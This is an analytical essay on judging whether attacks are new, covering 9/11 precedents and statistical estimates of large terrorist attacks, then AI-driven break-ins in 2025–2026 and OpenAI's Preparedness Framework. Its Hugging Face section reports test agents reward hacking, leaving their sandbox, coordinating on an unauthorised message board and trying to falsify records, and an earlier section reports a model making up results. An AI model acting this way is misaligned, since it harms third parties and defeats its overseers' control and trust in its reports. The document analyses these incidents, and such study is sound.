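Three features of the attack stand out. The attackers hijacked airliners, used vehicles as weapons in suicide attacks, and struck with several aircraft at once.

| Description | Earlier cases |
|---|---|
| Hijackers seize an airliner | Many, over several decades |
| Attackers use a vehicle as a weapon and die with it | Many truck bombings, and the boat attack on the USS Cole in October 2000 |
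| Hijackers seize several airliners at once | Palestinian militants seized three in one day in September 1970 |
| Attackers die in several vehicle attacks at once | The truck bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998 |
| Hijackers seize an airliner, meaning to die by destroying it over or in a city | Possibly Air France flight 8969, in December 1994 |
| Hijackers seize several airliners at once and crash them into buildings | None |

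Hijackings and suicide attacks with vehicles were both familiar. Each pair of the plot's three features had occurred together at least once, if the Air France case counts, and only the combination of all three was new. An analyst who compared the plot with past attacks two features at a time would have found nothing new in it.

The Air France case is the weakest precedent. An Algerian group seized the plane, and French commandos stormed it in Marseille before it could reach Paris. The 9/11 Commission judged, in the chapter of its report titled *Foresight-and Hindsight*, that the hijackers most likely meant to blow the plane up over Paris, though they may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The case is a precedent only if attempts count and the hijackers did mean to hit the tower. Someone who counts only completed attacks would find no earlier case of hijackers flying an airliner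 into a building.

Talk is an even weaker precedent than an attempt. In early 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, a member of a group in Manila that planned to put bombs on airliners, told the Philippine authorities that he and his accomplice Ramzi Yousef had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. There was no earlier event to serve as a precedent, but an analyst who wanted to know what such groups might do next would be foolish to ignore the conversation. The analyst has to decide whether to search among deeds, attempts or conversations, as well as how much detail to use.

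### What officials had considered

In May 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said she didn't think "anybody could have predicted that these people would take an airplane" and fly it into the World Trade Center. In the same answer, she said the same about using "a hijacked airplane as a missile" (White House, *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing*, 2002). The second description is much broader than the first, and people had already imagined attacks that fitted it. Rice accepted this in September, telling a reporter who raised the earlier intelligence, "Somebody did imagine it" (White House, *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice*, 2002).

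A narrower claim holds up better. Cincotta (2002), in *Cheney, Rice Respond to Past and Present Terrorist Threats*, reported that Rice and Vice President Dick Cheney said no report had anticipated hijacked planes striking the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The Commission's chapter contains nothing quite that specific. The closest is an uncorroborated report from August 1998 that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. Critics usually answered the broad claim. For example, *Suicide Scenario Was Nothing New*, a news report from May 2002, pointed out that the idea of al Qaeda using hijacked planes as missiles had come up many times since 1993.

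Several parts of the government had considered something similar. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen business jet towards Washington. Planners at NORAD, the North American air defence command, thought of an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

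Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration came closest to assessing the possibility properly. In August 1999 they listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways bin Laden might use a hijacked plane, but judged it unlikely and called it "an option of last resort". They thought his aim would be to free prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", and that hijackers who killed themselves could not negotiate for their release.

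This is good reasoning about hijackings. But a hijacking by al Qaeda would also belong to the class of al Qaeda attacks, and the men who had bombed two embassies a year earlier hadn't tried to negotiate with anyone. This was Venn's aggravated case, because the two overlapping classes supported opposite predictions. The analysts had some evidence for their choice of class, since intelligence from late 1998 connected bin Laden with a plan to hijack a plane and free Rahman. The 9/11 Commission still thought someone could have asked what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted.

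Senior officials across the government were also unsure whether al Qaeda was an especially nasty version of the terrorism Americans had lived with for decades or something radically new. Months before the attacks, the CIA's former head of counterterrorism analysis wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine the job around "catastrophic" terrorism, because most attacks weren't catastrophic. That remained true after 2001, but the argument relies on counting attacks, which is a poor way to measure harm if a single attack can kill more people than hundreds of others combined.

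By the Commission's count, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. Even Clarke, one of the most worried officials, asked Rice a week before the attacks to imagine a strike that killed "hundreds".

### Grouping attacks by the number of dead

Another approach is to group attacks by how many people they kill, regardless of how the attackers operate. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They estimated the chance that at least one attack in that period would kill 2,749 people or more, their figure for the attack in New York. They excluded that attack from the data so that it couldn't influence the estimate. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed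 about 500 people.

Small attacks say little about the frequency of huge ones, so Clauset and Woodard modelled only the tail, in most versions the attacks that killed at least ten people. There were 994 of these. Their main model is a power law, in which the share of these attacks that kill at least x people is

(x / 10)^−1.4.

Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. The formula implies about 104 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 40 with more than 100, while the database has 102 and 33, respectively.

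For x = 2,749, the share is about 0.000385, or one attack in 2,600. Multiplying this by 994 attacks gives an expected number of 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32%.

That calculation treats the exponent as known. To allow for uncertainty in it, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 new sets of attacks at random from the record, allowing repeats, then fitted the curve to each set and averaged the results. They also tried two curves that eventually fall faster than a power law, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, but couldn't determine from statistical tests which of the three fitted best.

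The journal published several replies. One of them, Reich and Porter's *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), used a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. The table combines its results with the original ones.

| Curve | Where the tail starts | Chance of an attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
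|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | Estimated each time, often 9 or 10 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalised Pareto | 10 deaths | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalised Pareto | 50 deaths | 1% | 0–7% |
| Generalised Pareto | 100 deaths | About 0% | 0–0.2% |

Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of such an attack at 11% to 35%, and concluded from this that the attack was not a statistical outlier. For comparison, the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%.

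The 11 September attack was more than five times as deadly as any other in the database, but under the power law it still fits the pattern of smaller attacks. About 9% of attacks that kill at least 500 people would also kill at least 2,749, because 5.5 to the power −1.4 is roughly 0.09. Human heights don't vary this much, since nobody is 5.5 times as tall as a two-metre person. When sizes follow a power law, the largest event on record is a poor guide to how large the next record will be.

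### Are 853 attacks comparable to this one?

Reich and Porter reached the opposite conclusion by changing the reference class. Their estimate is 9% if the tail contains the 853 attacks that killed more than ten people, but close to zero if it contains only the 33 that killed more than a hundred. They questioned whether there are "really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11" and compared the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States. Thunderstorms cause most of the rainfall there, but tropical storms cause most of the extremes, so records of thunderstorms may be of little help in predicting tropical storms.

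They did not dismiss the original study, and noted that power-law estimates change much less when the threshold moves. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) defended the power law as the only tail model with published explanations of how large terrorist attacks arise. It also warned that a flexible curve can overfit when few attacks remain above the threshold, but conceded that modern statistics offers no clear way to choose when the models conflict, because moving the threshold also changes the amount of data. For the same reason, AIC can't be used to choose between a class of 853 attacks and a class of 33.

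The estimate changed with the reference class. Using only attacks from before 1998, which were mostly international, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of at least one international attack that large over the whole period. For attacks in economically developed countries, they got 3% when their program set the threshold and 22.5% when they fixed it at ten deaths.

The 48% estimate for international attacks is higher than the comparable estimate for all attacks, which was 35%. They can't both be right, because every international attack is also an attack, so the chance of at least one huge attack of any kind can't be lower than the chance of a huge international one. Clauset and Woodard pointed out that the two 90% intervals overlap and recommended using the full data, but the estimate from the wider class isn't automatically more accurate.

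Gill (2013), in another reply with the same title as Reich and Porter's, doubted that forty years of terrorism form one stable process. Western European groups had faded, while Chechen terrorism had emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed. Conflicts also differ from place to place, so a single worldwide curve may not describe any of them well. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024), which models armed groups as merging and breaking apart, cites a survey of conflicts and terrorism in which power-law exponents ranged from 1.37 to 5.21. On that scale, Clauset and Woodard's exponent is 2.4, one more than the 1.4 in the formula above. If every tail started at ten deaths, an attack in the tail would have about a one in eight chance of killing at least 2,749 people with the lowest exponent, and less than a one in ten billion chance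 with the highest.

Counting deaths also requires deciding what one attack is. Schoenberg (2013), who compared terrorism with earthquakes in a further reply, noted that it can be hard to tell where one event ends and another begins. The figure of 2,749 covers the two crashes in New York as one attack and leaves out the Pentagon and Pennsylvania. If the New York crashes are instead counted as two attacks, each with half the deaths, the power-law formula gives more than a 60% chance of at least one attack as large as either.

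Deaths may be the wrong measure of an attack's size. In May 2013 two men murdered a British soldier in London, a week after coordinated attacks in Iraq had killed 449 people. Gill observed that nearly everyone in Western countries heard about the murder at once, while few noticed the attacks in Iraq. If terrorists mainly want to frighten people, the murder was arguably the bigger attack. Clauset and Woodard chose to measure deaths knowing that they could have used injuries, economic cost or political effect instead.

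The stated intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities. In two of their six set-ups, intervals meant to contain the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The range from 11% to 35% is therefore best read as the result of one reasonable way of grouping attacks. Still, it undermines the idea that nothing in the record could have prepared anyone for an attack on that scale.

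### Finding forerunners afterwards

People who look for precedents after an attack choose their search terms from what happened, which makes precedents easier to find. A person who searched the archives in 2002 knew to look for planes, suicide attackers and tall buildings, and would soon find the cases of the Eiffel Tower, Murad and the Libyans. Someone searching in 2000 might just as sensibly have looked for poison, car bombs or explosives in luggage.

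The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested a closely related effect in experiments published in 1975, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some students, often falsely, that one of the four had happened, and told the others nothing about the outcome. Students who weren't told an outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average.

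Students who believed different sides had won thought different facts mattered. On a seven-point scale, those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

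These findings are famous, but attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations.

Surveys about terrorism support this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, asked people how their estimates of the risk had changed after the 2001 attacks. More than half said their estimates hadn't risen. Viscusi and Zeckhauser treated this as hindsight bias, since a major attack should raise anyone's estimate of a risk that had seemed small and very uncertain. Some respondents may have been worried all along, and a survey taken afterwards can't easily identify them. Fischhoff later studied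 Americans' memories of their own fears about terrorism. In Medical News Today (2005), he sensibly advised people who judge past decisions to consult records from the time instead of relying on memory.

The records support critics of the claim that nobody could have predicted the attacks. The aviation analysts' paper dates from 1999, and Murad spoke six years before the attacks, so neither account relied on hindsight. But Clarke told the Commission that warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands. Intelligence officers were also writing about missiles aimed at aircraft, biological weapons and hostage plots. The records show that people had imagined a suicide hijacking, but not that anyone had a good reason to give that warning priority over the others.

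### What an analyst could have used in August 2001

The narrowest-class rule would have been little help to an analyst in August 2001 deciding how seriously to take the possibility of such an attack. Hijackings were common enough for reliable statistics, but past cases suggested that the hijackers would negotiate. Al Qaeda's own attacks were a better guide to whether the attackers expected to live, but there had been only a few. A Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind of attack would have depended on how the analyst sorted past attacks, and it would not have shown which new kind to expect.

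The analyst could have used the size of attacks. Clauset and Woodard's estimate of 48% relied only on attacks from before 1998, so the data already existed, although nobody would yet have had a reason to choose 2,749 deaths as the threshold. Spread evenly over forty years, 48% is about 1.6% a year. An insurer could use that number, but an airport manager couldn't, because it covers truck bombs as well as hijacked planes.

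History can be misleading even for broad trends. In a reply to the same study, White (2013) imagined someone in 1864 forecasting how many American presidents would be assassinated over the next forty years. None had been assassinated before, so a forecaster relying on the record would have predicted none, but three were. White still defended statistics against terrorism scholars who think each attack is too distinctive to be grouped with others and counted. He argued that statisticians study the process behind the attacks and don't try to predict particular ones.

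The Commission suggested a way to find a useful description without waiting for a precedent. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They imagined how an enemy might attack, identified signs of preparation, collected intelligence on those signs and prepared defences. The Commission found that nobody had regularly applied this method to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

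The 9/11 Commission thought that applying the method to aircraft would soon have exposed a difficulty for the attackers, who needed someone both willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for. An FBI report in July 2001 had raised possible terrorist interest in flight schools in Arizona, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at one in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". "Suicide attackers who need a pilot" is a more useful description than "a hijacking" because it gives people something to look for without having to guess the target.

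The Commission was writing with hindsight too, as it acknowledged. Analysts who applied the method to every imaginable attack would have had many signs to watch, most of them for attacks that never came. It is hard to know whether flight training would have stood out among them.

Some decisions needed less foresight than others. Rice argued that the warnings were too general to act on because they gave no time, place or method. That is a fair objection to closing the country's airports, but a weaker one to strengthening cockpit doors, which would have made sense against hijackers of any kind. Deciding what to tell the crews was harder, because cooperation may save lives when hijackers want to negotiate but is disastrous when they want to fly the plane into a building. The aviation analysts' distinction between the two kinds of hijacking therefore mattered for the crews' training, even though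 they thought suicide hijackings unlikely and had no completed example of one.

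## Break-ins carried out by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Analysts of computer break-ins share a public catalogue, ATT&CK, whereas the aviation analysts of 1999 had to decide for themselves how to sort hijackings. But ATT&CK describes attacks at several levels of detail, and the choice of level still matters a lot when judging whether an attack is new, as three break-ins that came to light between November 2025 and October 2026 show. In each case, someone announced a first of some kind, and someone else replied that most of the attack was old.

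### A catalogue with four levels

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, which it describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of a break-in, and a technique is a general way of achieving it. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular occasion.

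| Level | Example | Entries in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Get into a network for the first time | 15 |
| Technique | Send a deceptive message | 227 |
| Sub-technique | Attach a harmful file to the message | 479 |
| Procedure | One group sends such a file to the staff of one company | No fixed number |

The counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October and cover the catalogue's main section, which deals with company and government networks. Smaller sections cover phones and industrial equipment.

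The broadest description of a takeover plan, "gain resources and avoid detection", belongs at the top level, that of tactics. The tactic Resource Development consists of gathering what an attack will need, and until April 2026 the tactic Defense Evasion consisted of avoiding detection. Nearly every intruder does both, so nearly every intrusion has thousands of precedents at this level. An attack would be new here only if the attacker had an aim that no earlier attacker had at any stage of a break-in.

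MITRE revises the catalogue about twice a year. Version 18 came out in October 2025, as ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) reported, and versions 19 and 20 followed in April and October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, one of the biggest changes in version 19 was splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding among legitimate activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or weakening security controls. Version 20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI.

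D3 Security wrote in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28", the day of the split. But whether an attack counted as new could have changed. Suppose a company had only ever dealt with intruders who hid, and that morning it met one who switched off its alarms. The company would have seen this tactic before under the old list but not under the new one.

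A break-in combines many techniques, and new combinations are easy to find. The 227 techniques make 25,651 possible pairs and 1,923,825 sets of three. The same section of the catalogue lists 57 campaigns. If each had used 20 techniques, together they could have covered at most 10,830 pairs (42%) and 64,980 sets of three (3.4%). Many of the missing combinations would make no sense as attacks, and MITRE also records what groups did outside these campaigns. Still, an attacker using only familiar techniques could easily produce a set of three that none of the campaigns contains. Someone who calls an attack the first of its kind therefore needs to explain why the new combination matters.

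### What Anthropic called a first

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its model, Claude. The operators belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently.

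Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes a claim to be first in its title. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes a longer one, that this was the "first documented case of agentic AI successfully obtaining access" to "high-value" targets to gather intelligence. Each qualification removes possible precedents. "Documented" excludes unreported attacks, and "agentic" excludes hackers who only asked a chatbot for advice. "Successfully" excludes failed attempts, "high-value" excludes break-ins at less valuable targets, and the purpose of gathering intelligence excludes theft and extortion.

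A claim with this many qualifications can still be true and important, but it's easy to misremember. The law firm's title omits espionage and adds "large-scale", which makes it a different claim with different possible precedents. A reader who remembers only "the first AI cyberattack" is remembering a third claim, much broader than Anthropic's.

Critics described the campaign by its steps. Anthropic itself reported that the operators relied mostly on openly available tools that security testers also use, with little software of their own. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Other researchers compared Claude to older hacking tools, which had automated parts of the job for decades without transforming what attackers could do. ATT&CK supports the critics here, since the phases Piscitello lists, from reconnaissance to the removal of data,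 closely follow its tactics.

Some researchers also doubted the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic had reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, so people had to check them. The figure also depends on how one divides up the work. Counting every command gives the model nearly all the credit, while counting only major decisions, such as whom to spy on and whether to go further, gives people a much larger share.

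Anthropic and its critics could both be right, because Anthropic was describing who did the work and the critics were describing what the work consisted of. The critics' description is more useful to a company deciding what to fix, since existing fixes still work against old techniques. Someone estimating how much spying to expect needs Anthropic's description. A team that hands 80% to 90% of its work to a model has only a fifth to a tenth of it left to do. If labour were the only limit, the same people could run five to ten times as many campaigns without needing a new technique.

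### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intrusion differed "in one important way" from anything the company had handled before, because an autonomous system of AI agents had driven it from start to finish. The company didn't know whose agents they were, and five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

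OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a target program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6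 Sol, which the public can use.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, but many of the tasks were impossible to complete that way. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says the agents went looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues found a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could work out the correct string for any task. They kept going because they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer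 never read those records, and an agent could have passed by handing in the string.

The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI models sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. The models found that 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%.

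These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. LessWrong forum readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also objected that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to a few weeks and seven questions, and could remove material from the published report. OpenAI's simpler explanation may well be right for some agents. But in both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and nobody had asked them to break into another company.

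Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but nearly all of these carried on. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to some data because it considered this manipulation. The investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

### Steps, actor, coordination and motive

The steps in these break-ins were the least novel part. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security professionals, that "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not". OpenAI agreed that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The agents did find several zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could repair them. Each zero-day is a new flaw by definition, but using one is a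 routine kind of step that analysts have seen many attackers take.

Whether the Hugging Face break-in involved a new kind of attacker depends on how much independence the description requires. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it "one of the first documented cases" of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, which allows for earlier cases such as the previous year's espionage campaign. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) called it the "first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". If "autonomous" means that no human directed the attack, the espionage campaign is not a precedent, because people had assigned Claude its tasks.

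However, software had broken into computers without human direction long before. In 1988, a self-copying program released by the student Robert Morris spread to thousands of machines, well beyond what he had intended. Morris had written the program's methods in advance, whereas the agents of 2026 chose their own target and worked out how to reach it. A description that excludes the 1988 program has to include that difference. Including it seems sensible, because a defender who knows a program's methods can block them everywhere, but an agent that meets a block may look for another way in.

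OpenAI's own claim was about coordination, and it called the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents assigned one another work, agreed on rules for vetoing risky actions, and passed on their notes when they were running out of time. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack gathered pace took part in it.

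Even this incident had a precedent inside OpenAI. By the company's account, agents in training had started leaving one another messages in May, and in late June agents taking the same test took control of an internal OpenAI system and shared what they learned. That episode fits the description "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" quite well, unless OpenAI counts it as part of the same incident. It didn't serve as a warning, because outsiders hadn't heard of it and, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not recognised its significance.

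The motive is ordinary for misbehaviour by AI systems, though it looks bizarre next to those of other intruders, who usually want money, secrets or disruption. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI said this was a long-standing problem that it had described a decade earlier. Agents had also left their test environments to cheat before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents that Anthropic had reported and dozens more that METR had documented across the major AI companies.

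The break-in therefore belonged to two overlapping reference classes, computer intrusions and reward hacks, and comparing it with each led to almost opposite conclusions about what was new. Its methods were familiar from earlier intrusions but startling for a reward hack, while its motive was familiar from earlier reward hacks but strange for an intrusion.

Much of the disagreement about how alarming the Hugging Face attack was comes from comparing it with different earlier cases. The SANS analysis compared it with intrusions and told readers to resist the idea that "the sky is falling". Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compared it with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked at an answer file. Cotra, one of the three investigators, listed five surprises: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, their actual goals,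 their willingness to sacrifice for one another, and their attempts to falsify records of what they did. Measured from those earlier cases, Cotra wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

SANS and Cotra did not have the same facts. SANS published before the investigators reported, when the agents seemed to have wanted an answer key. But the new facts mostly concern motive and coordination, and would not have made the techniques less mundane. Cotra's percentage also depends on the features chosen. It measures what the agents were inclined to do, including how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how far they would deceive. Someone who measured control over human institutions would put the agents very near the start, because they held parts of one company's systems for a few days before the company, Hugging Face, shut them out.

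The two classes also support different predictions, as the two classes of hijacking did in 2001. An analyst reasoning from earlier intrusions would expect the attacker to demand a ransom, sell the data or try to keep its access for a long time, while one reasoning from reward hacks would expect it to look for anything connected with the test and then stop. The second prediction was closer. One of the main coordinating agents seems to have dropped the attack after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, although activity fell mainly because many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face's staff could hardly have made the second prediction at the time, because they didn't know that the intruder was taking a test.

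Whether the event had been forecast also depends on how specifically it is described. Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. The commenter who selected the investigators' report for wider attention on LessWrong wrote that people had long predicted such behaviour "in the macro", but reported not having foreseen details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own chances.

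### The victim's own AI

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a long-running campaign called TraderTraitor. Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, these attackers were people with an ordinary motive.

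Many commentators still saw the theft as a turning point. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history and the start of a "terrifying new era". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) took this remark as blaming AI for the breach.

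Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed about what was new. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal said the new thing was not that the attacker had AI but "that the victim did". On 20 October the attackers had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considered everything else classic, including a fake recruiter, a harmful file and reused passwords, and said that "none of it required a model".

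Segal explains what happened at Binance better than Zhao does, because Segal goes through the known steps of the theft and asks which of them needed AI. Zhao could still be right about hacking in general.

Segal's one new element is new only when described in enough detail. Intruders have turned their victims' own software against them for decades, and ATT&CK's Stealth tactic covers hiding among legitimate activity. There are few precedents for using the victim's own AI tool, but there are some. In August 2025, attackers who had tampered with Nx, a popular package for programmers, used AI tools already installed on victims' computers to search for valuable files. This doesn't contradict Segal's claim, which was narrower than the headline version. Segal called Binance the first *large* incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI.

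Segal was talking about the method, not the amount stolen, which was also new. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean campaign for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. So there was a precedent for stealing more than $1 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, but not for stealing more than $6 billion. Someone can make any record theft unprecedented by setting the threshold just below it. The size of the loss doesn't help an engineer decide which weakness to repair, but it matters a great deal to an insurer who had treated $1.5 billion as the worst case.

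Each of the three break-ins was new in some features and routine in others.

| Feature | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Familiar | Familiar in kind, with some newly found flaws | Familiar, apart from the victim's AI tool |
| Actor | New: a model did most of the work under human direction | New: agents with no human direction | Familiar: a state-backed group |
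| Coordination | Familiar: people assigned the tasks | New: hundreds of agents organised themselves | Familiar |
| Scale | About 30 targets, familiar for spies | New: about 700 agents attacked one company | New: $6.3 billion |
| Motive | Familiar: spying | Familiar for AI systems, strange for intruders | Familiar: money |

The table gives every new feature the same weight, but some mattered much more than others. We can compare them by imagining each event without its new feature. If Binance had owned no AI tools, the attackers would have needed another way to reach two of the engineers, and they might well have found one, given how much they managed with old methods. Without Claude, the spies would probably have needed more staff or fewer targets. But without the AI agents, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened at all, because no person had wanted it.

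## OpenAI's safety threshold for threats with "no ready precedent"

Under OpenAI's safety rules, when a model needs safeguards depends partly on whether the threat it poses is new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing a model that makes existing threats much worse. If a model could create a new kind of threat, safeguards are required during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

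Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, calls these two levels High and Critical. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to harm. Critical capabilities create a real chance of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Critical capabilities as "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A High model also needs security controls during development, but most of its safeguards aren't required until release.

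OpenAI turned these definitions into specific thresholds for three kinds of capability.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or develops a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies given only a general goal |
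| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The line between known and new is clearest in biology. OpenAI describes the harm at the High level as more frequent attacks by non-state groups using "known reference-class threats", which assumes that someone has already sorted past threats into a class. But a model can also reach Critical without creating a new weapon, if it can develop a known, regulated biological agent with no human involved. The self-improvement thresholds compare the model with researchers or measure the speed of progress, and don't mention novelty.

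In its list of changes, OpenAI adds that both general definitions apply "under the relevant threat model", meaning its account of who might cause the harm and how. Whether a threat has a precedent therefore depends on how OpenAI's staff describe it. OpenAI doesn't define "ready", so it's unclear whether a precedent must be recent, well documented or just similar enough.

### What the "net new" test puts into the description

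OpenAI uses another test of novelty to decide which capabilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" without the most advanced AI, for example with the tools available in 2021. The description covers whether the outcome was possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

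This test is based on what people could do, so an attack that nobody has tried isn't net new if a group could have carried it out with the tools of 2021. The test therefore avoids the ambiguity of "nobody has done it before". The drawback is that analysts have to estimate whether an untried attack was possible, whereas they can search records for an earlier attack.

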